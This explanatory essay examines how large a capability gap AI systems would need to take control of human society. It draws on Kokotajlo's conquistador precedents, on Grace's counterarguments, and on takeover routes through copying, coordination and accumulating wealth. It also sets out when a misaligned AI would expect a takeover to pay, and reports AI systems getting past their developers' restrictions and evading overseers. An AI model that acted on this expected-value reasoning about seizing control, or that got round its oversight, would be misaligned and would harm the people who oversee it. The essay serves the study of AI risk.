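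Overestimating a lead is also dangerous. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) warn of an all-out race driven by the belief that the first country to build artificial general intelligence will have an overwhelming and lasting advantage. In policy exercises described in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), participants who expected a first-mover advantage favoured a more aggressive response that would have bypassed the US government's usual procedures.

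### Three conquests with small forces

Kokotajlo argues in *Cortes Pizarro and Afonso as precedents for takeover* that domination may not require a large lead in either technology or wealth. The essay is about three conquerors of the early sixteenth century. Hernán Cortés defeated the Aztec Empire and Francisco Pizarro the Inca Empire. Afonso de Albuquerque seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually with only about a thousand European soldiers.

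Kokotajlo thinks technology was necessary for these victories but not sufficient. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a talk about the essay, he notes that the Spaniards' guns took two minutes to reload and that many of the men swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour. He doubts that 500 local warriors could have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them and left. He attributes the rest of the advantage to strategic and diplomatic skill, which the Europeans had learned in earlier conquests.

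On this account, conquest is largely persuading people to obey. Each victory brings new allies for the next battle, so a small force doesn't have to be stronger than all its opponents at once. Kokotajlo puts the native share of Cortés's army at 98 percent, which would make the whole army 50 times as large as its Spanish core.

Several readers objected that European diseases, especially smallpox, were the main reason the conquests succeeded. Kokotajlo replied that disease didn't help Albuquerque, and that it can't have reduced the American empires' strength by more than about 90 percent. With a 90 percent reduction, a force that defeated a region 10,000 times its size still defeated the equivalent of one 1,000 times its size. But a society that loses most of its people may also lose its chain of command. If its strength fell by 99.9 percent, the ratio would be only 10 to 1, and the two American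 cases would be much weaker evidence for his view.

The allies also had their own aims. Many indigenous peoples wanted help against the strongest local power, and the Spaniards at first left much of the existing system of local rulers and tribute in place. This supports Kokotajlo's emphasis on diplomacy, but it also means that a large coalition defeated the Aztecs, and a newcomer can build such a coalition only where people are already divided.

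The role of luck is hard to judge. Cortés and Pizarro both came close to failure, and Kokotajlo estimates that about six to twelve other expeditions wandered around the Americas without finding much, then died out. He doubts that three such successes from one small part of Europe within a few decades were a coincidence. The record is also biased. Gardiner notes in *The Aztec Empire* that Spanish sources presented the conquest as a just war and belittled the native population to excuse Spanish brutality. After reading three books by historians, Kokotajlo said he still stood by his essay.

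The cases are good evidence that a side can win control of a much larger society without being better at everything. A lead in a few skills, such as fighting and forming alliances, was enough against divided opponents who had never faced such an attack. We can't tell from three successes how often such attempts work, or how large the lead in those skills has to be.

### From "more capable than us" to "able to take control"

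The comparison with apes is a simple version of the argument that a more intelligent AI would dominate people. Grace (2022) reconstructs a fuller version in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*. In this version, superhuman AI systems will probably pursue goals, most of their goals will be very bad for people, and enough such systems will be able to take control of the future. Grace then lists the gaps she sees in each part.

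The claim that they will be able to take control covers three different routes, which depend on different kinds of capability gap:

- **Overwhelming capability.** The systems are so far ahead in technology and strategy that they can defeat humanity quickly. This requires a very large gap.
- **One destructive idea.** A system finds a way to do enormous damage that a mind only slightly better than ours could find. This requires a lead in one skill, and the system may be worse than people at everything else.
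- **Gradual accumulation.** The systems keep gaining money and influence faster than people do. This requires only that they stay ahead, but the size of their lead determines how long it takes.

If AI systems own 1 percent of the world's wealth, and their wealth grows by 10 percent a year while everyone else's grows by 5 percent, they will own half after about 99 years. If their wealth grows by 30 percent a year, they will own half after about 22 years. If the systems' human owners keep the profits, as Grace expects, the systems accumulate nothing, however capable they are.

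### Copies, speed and coordination

Grace argues that surpassing one person is very different from surpassing a society. The Manhattan Project employed about a hundred thousand people for several years. The mathematician John von Neumann was one of them, and the project still took years despite his extraordinary ability. If it took three years, one AI system that did each person's work ten times as fast would need 30,000 years to do it alone. A hundred thousand copies of that system would need less than four months if they never had to wait for materials or experiments.

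The number of copies can therefore matter much more than the capability gap. A hundred thousand copies, each 10 percent less productive than the average project member, would take about three years and four months, only slightly longer than the people took. Grace accepts that the important factors are the total amount of AI thinking and how much of it serves the systems' own goals. She thinks systems that together slightly surpass von Neumann probably couldn't take over the world, but systems with the combined ability of a million human civilisations probably could.

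Readers replied that copying could quickly produce the larger total, since a developer with one system at von Neumann's level can run many. *Intermediate Superintelligence*, an essay about AI that is modestly better than people at almost all economically important tasks, adds that such systems wouldn't get tired, and that a team could copy whichever member had the expertise it needed. But it predicts diminishing returns, because a million Einsteins would spend much of their time on routine work or waiting for experimental results. AI researchers of any ability also have to wait for expensive computers to train new models.

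Copies also have to work together. Members of a conspiracy may disagree, betray one another or leak the plan. Several of Grace's readers expect copies of one AI system to coordinate much better because they have the same goals. But two copies that each want power for themselves are rivals even though their goals are identical, so the copies also have to want the same result.

### People with tools

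The size of the gap also depends on the tools people have. Grace's example is an AI system that makes art much faster than a person could in 2015, but hardly faster than a person using the image generators of 2022. If people always have tools almost as good as the most capable independent systems, the gap may stay small.

A reader replied that two AI systems will beat a person working with one AI system once the person is the weaker partner. Whether this is true depends on the task. If an AI system makes a decision every minute and a person needs five minutes to check each one, the pair takes six times as long as the system alone. But a day spent consulting a person adds less than 0.3 percent to a year-long research project. Grace therefore expects independent systems to have their greatest advantage in fast-moving situations, while people with good tools may keep up on large, important,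 one-off tasks.

She also doubts that there is always much room for improvement above the human level. Weather is so chaotic that even a far more capable forecaster may not see much further ahead. In a contest, however, a system only has to be better than its opponent. One reader argued that slightly better business decisions or military tactics could be enough to defeat a competitor or another country. This is possible in a winner-take-all contest, but the result also depends on what each side starts with, as it does in chess when a player gives up a queen.

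### Power without superior intelligence

Power also depends on money, legal rights, allies and trust, and Grace sees no reason to assume that intelligence eventually outweighs them all. Elephants are more intelligent than gnats but don't rule over them. According to an estimate she cites, people with an IQ of 130 earn roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, an advantage that falls well short of domination. AI systems might own no property, hold no office and lack people's trust.

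Salaries don't show what a clever person could seize by breaking the law, because people earn them under laws that stop them from taking what others own. One reader also pointed out that studies of income rarely include many people with IQs above 130. And an AI system may not need rights or property of its own if it can influence people who have them. In his essay on the conquests, Kokotajlo imagines a human faction that wins a conflict with the help of AI advisers, which by the end have become the faction's real rulers.

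Grace's most general objection is that the argument would also apply to corporations. They can do far more than any individual, they pursue goals that differ from most people's, and they seek power, yet people mostly keep them under control. Readers answered that corporations consist of people, who quarrel, leak secrets and may refuse to do terrible things. Grace, who anticipated this answer, says that if those differences explain why corporations are safe, the argument about AI has to include them, because superior capability alone isn't enough to establish the danger.

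History isn't entirely reassuring about corporations either. One reader of Kokotajlo's essay recalled that the East India Company told Robert Clive to set up a modest trading post in Bengal and stay out of local politics. Clive instead persuaded the commander of the ruler's army to change sides, and the company eventually won the right to collect Bengal's taxes.

### Why a system would want control

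The ability to take control is dangerous only if a system's aims lead it to use that ability. Grace thinks many systems won't have such aims. One that cares mostly about winning a timed chess game has no reason to spend that time gathering resources. A system may also pursue its goal as a person might try to make a supermarket chain profitable, without looking for every possible way to raise profits.

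Grace also suggests that the values an AI system learns from human examples may be close enough to ours to be safe, much as image generators learned to produce convincing faces without anyone listing the parts of a face. A reader replied that faces are visible, whereas a system has to infer our values from our behaviour, which includes our mistakes. A badly drawn face is also easier to notice than a slightly wrong value.

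Even a system whose goals conflict with ours may find a takeover too risky. Suppose it gets 90 percent of what it wants by doing its assigned work, and that a takeover would get it everything if it succeeded and nothing if it failed. If it maximises its expected result, it should attempt a takeover only if the chance of success is above 90 percent. If its work gets it only 1 percent of what it wants, a 2 percent chance is enough. The capability gap needed to make a system dangerous therefore depends partly on how much it can get without a takeover.

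### A system and its overseers

For people who must control a particular system, the relevant gap is between that system and its overseers, with all their tools, on the task at hand. An overseer doesn't always have to be as good at the task as the system, because checking an answer can be easier than producing one. Finding two large prime numbers whose product is a given 200-digit number can be extremely hard, but anyone with a computer can check an answer by multiplying. A long business plan whose results will be visible only in ten years is much harder to check.

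Modelling work has found that oversight becomes harder as this gap widens. But a system can cause trouble without being ahead of people overall. Nobody had shown that the AI systems that got past their developers' restrictions in the 2026 incidents surpassed humans in general. A system may be a poor strategist and still find a network weakness that its overseers have missed.

*Intermediate Superintelligence*, written around the time of GPT-4, predicts a messy period of years or even decades in which people can practise managing systems that are smarter than they are in some ways. The value of that practice depends on whether people survive their mistakes and learn from them. Suppose a system gets past its overseers in 1 percent of its attempts, and one success does irreversible harm. If it can make 100 independent attempts, it has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once, compared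 with 1 percent if the overseers shut it down for good after the first failed attempt.
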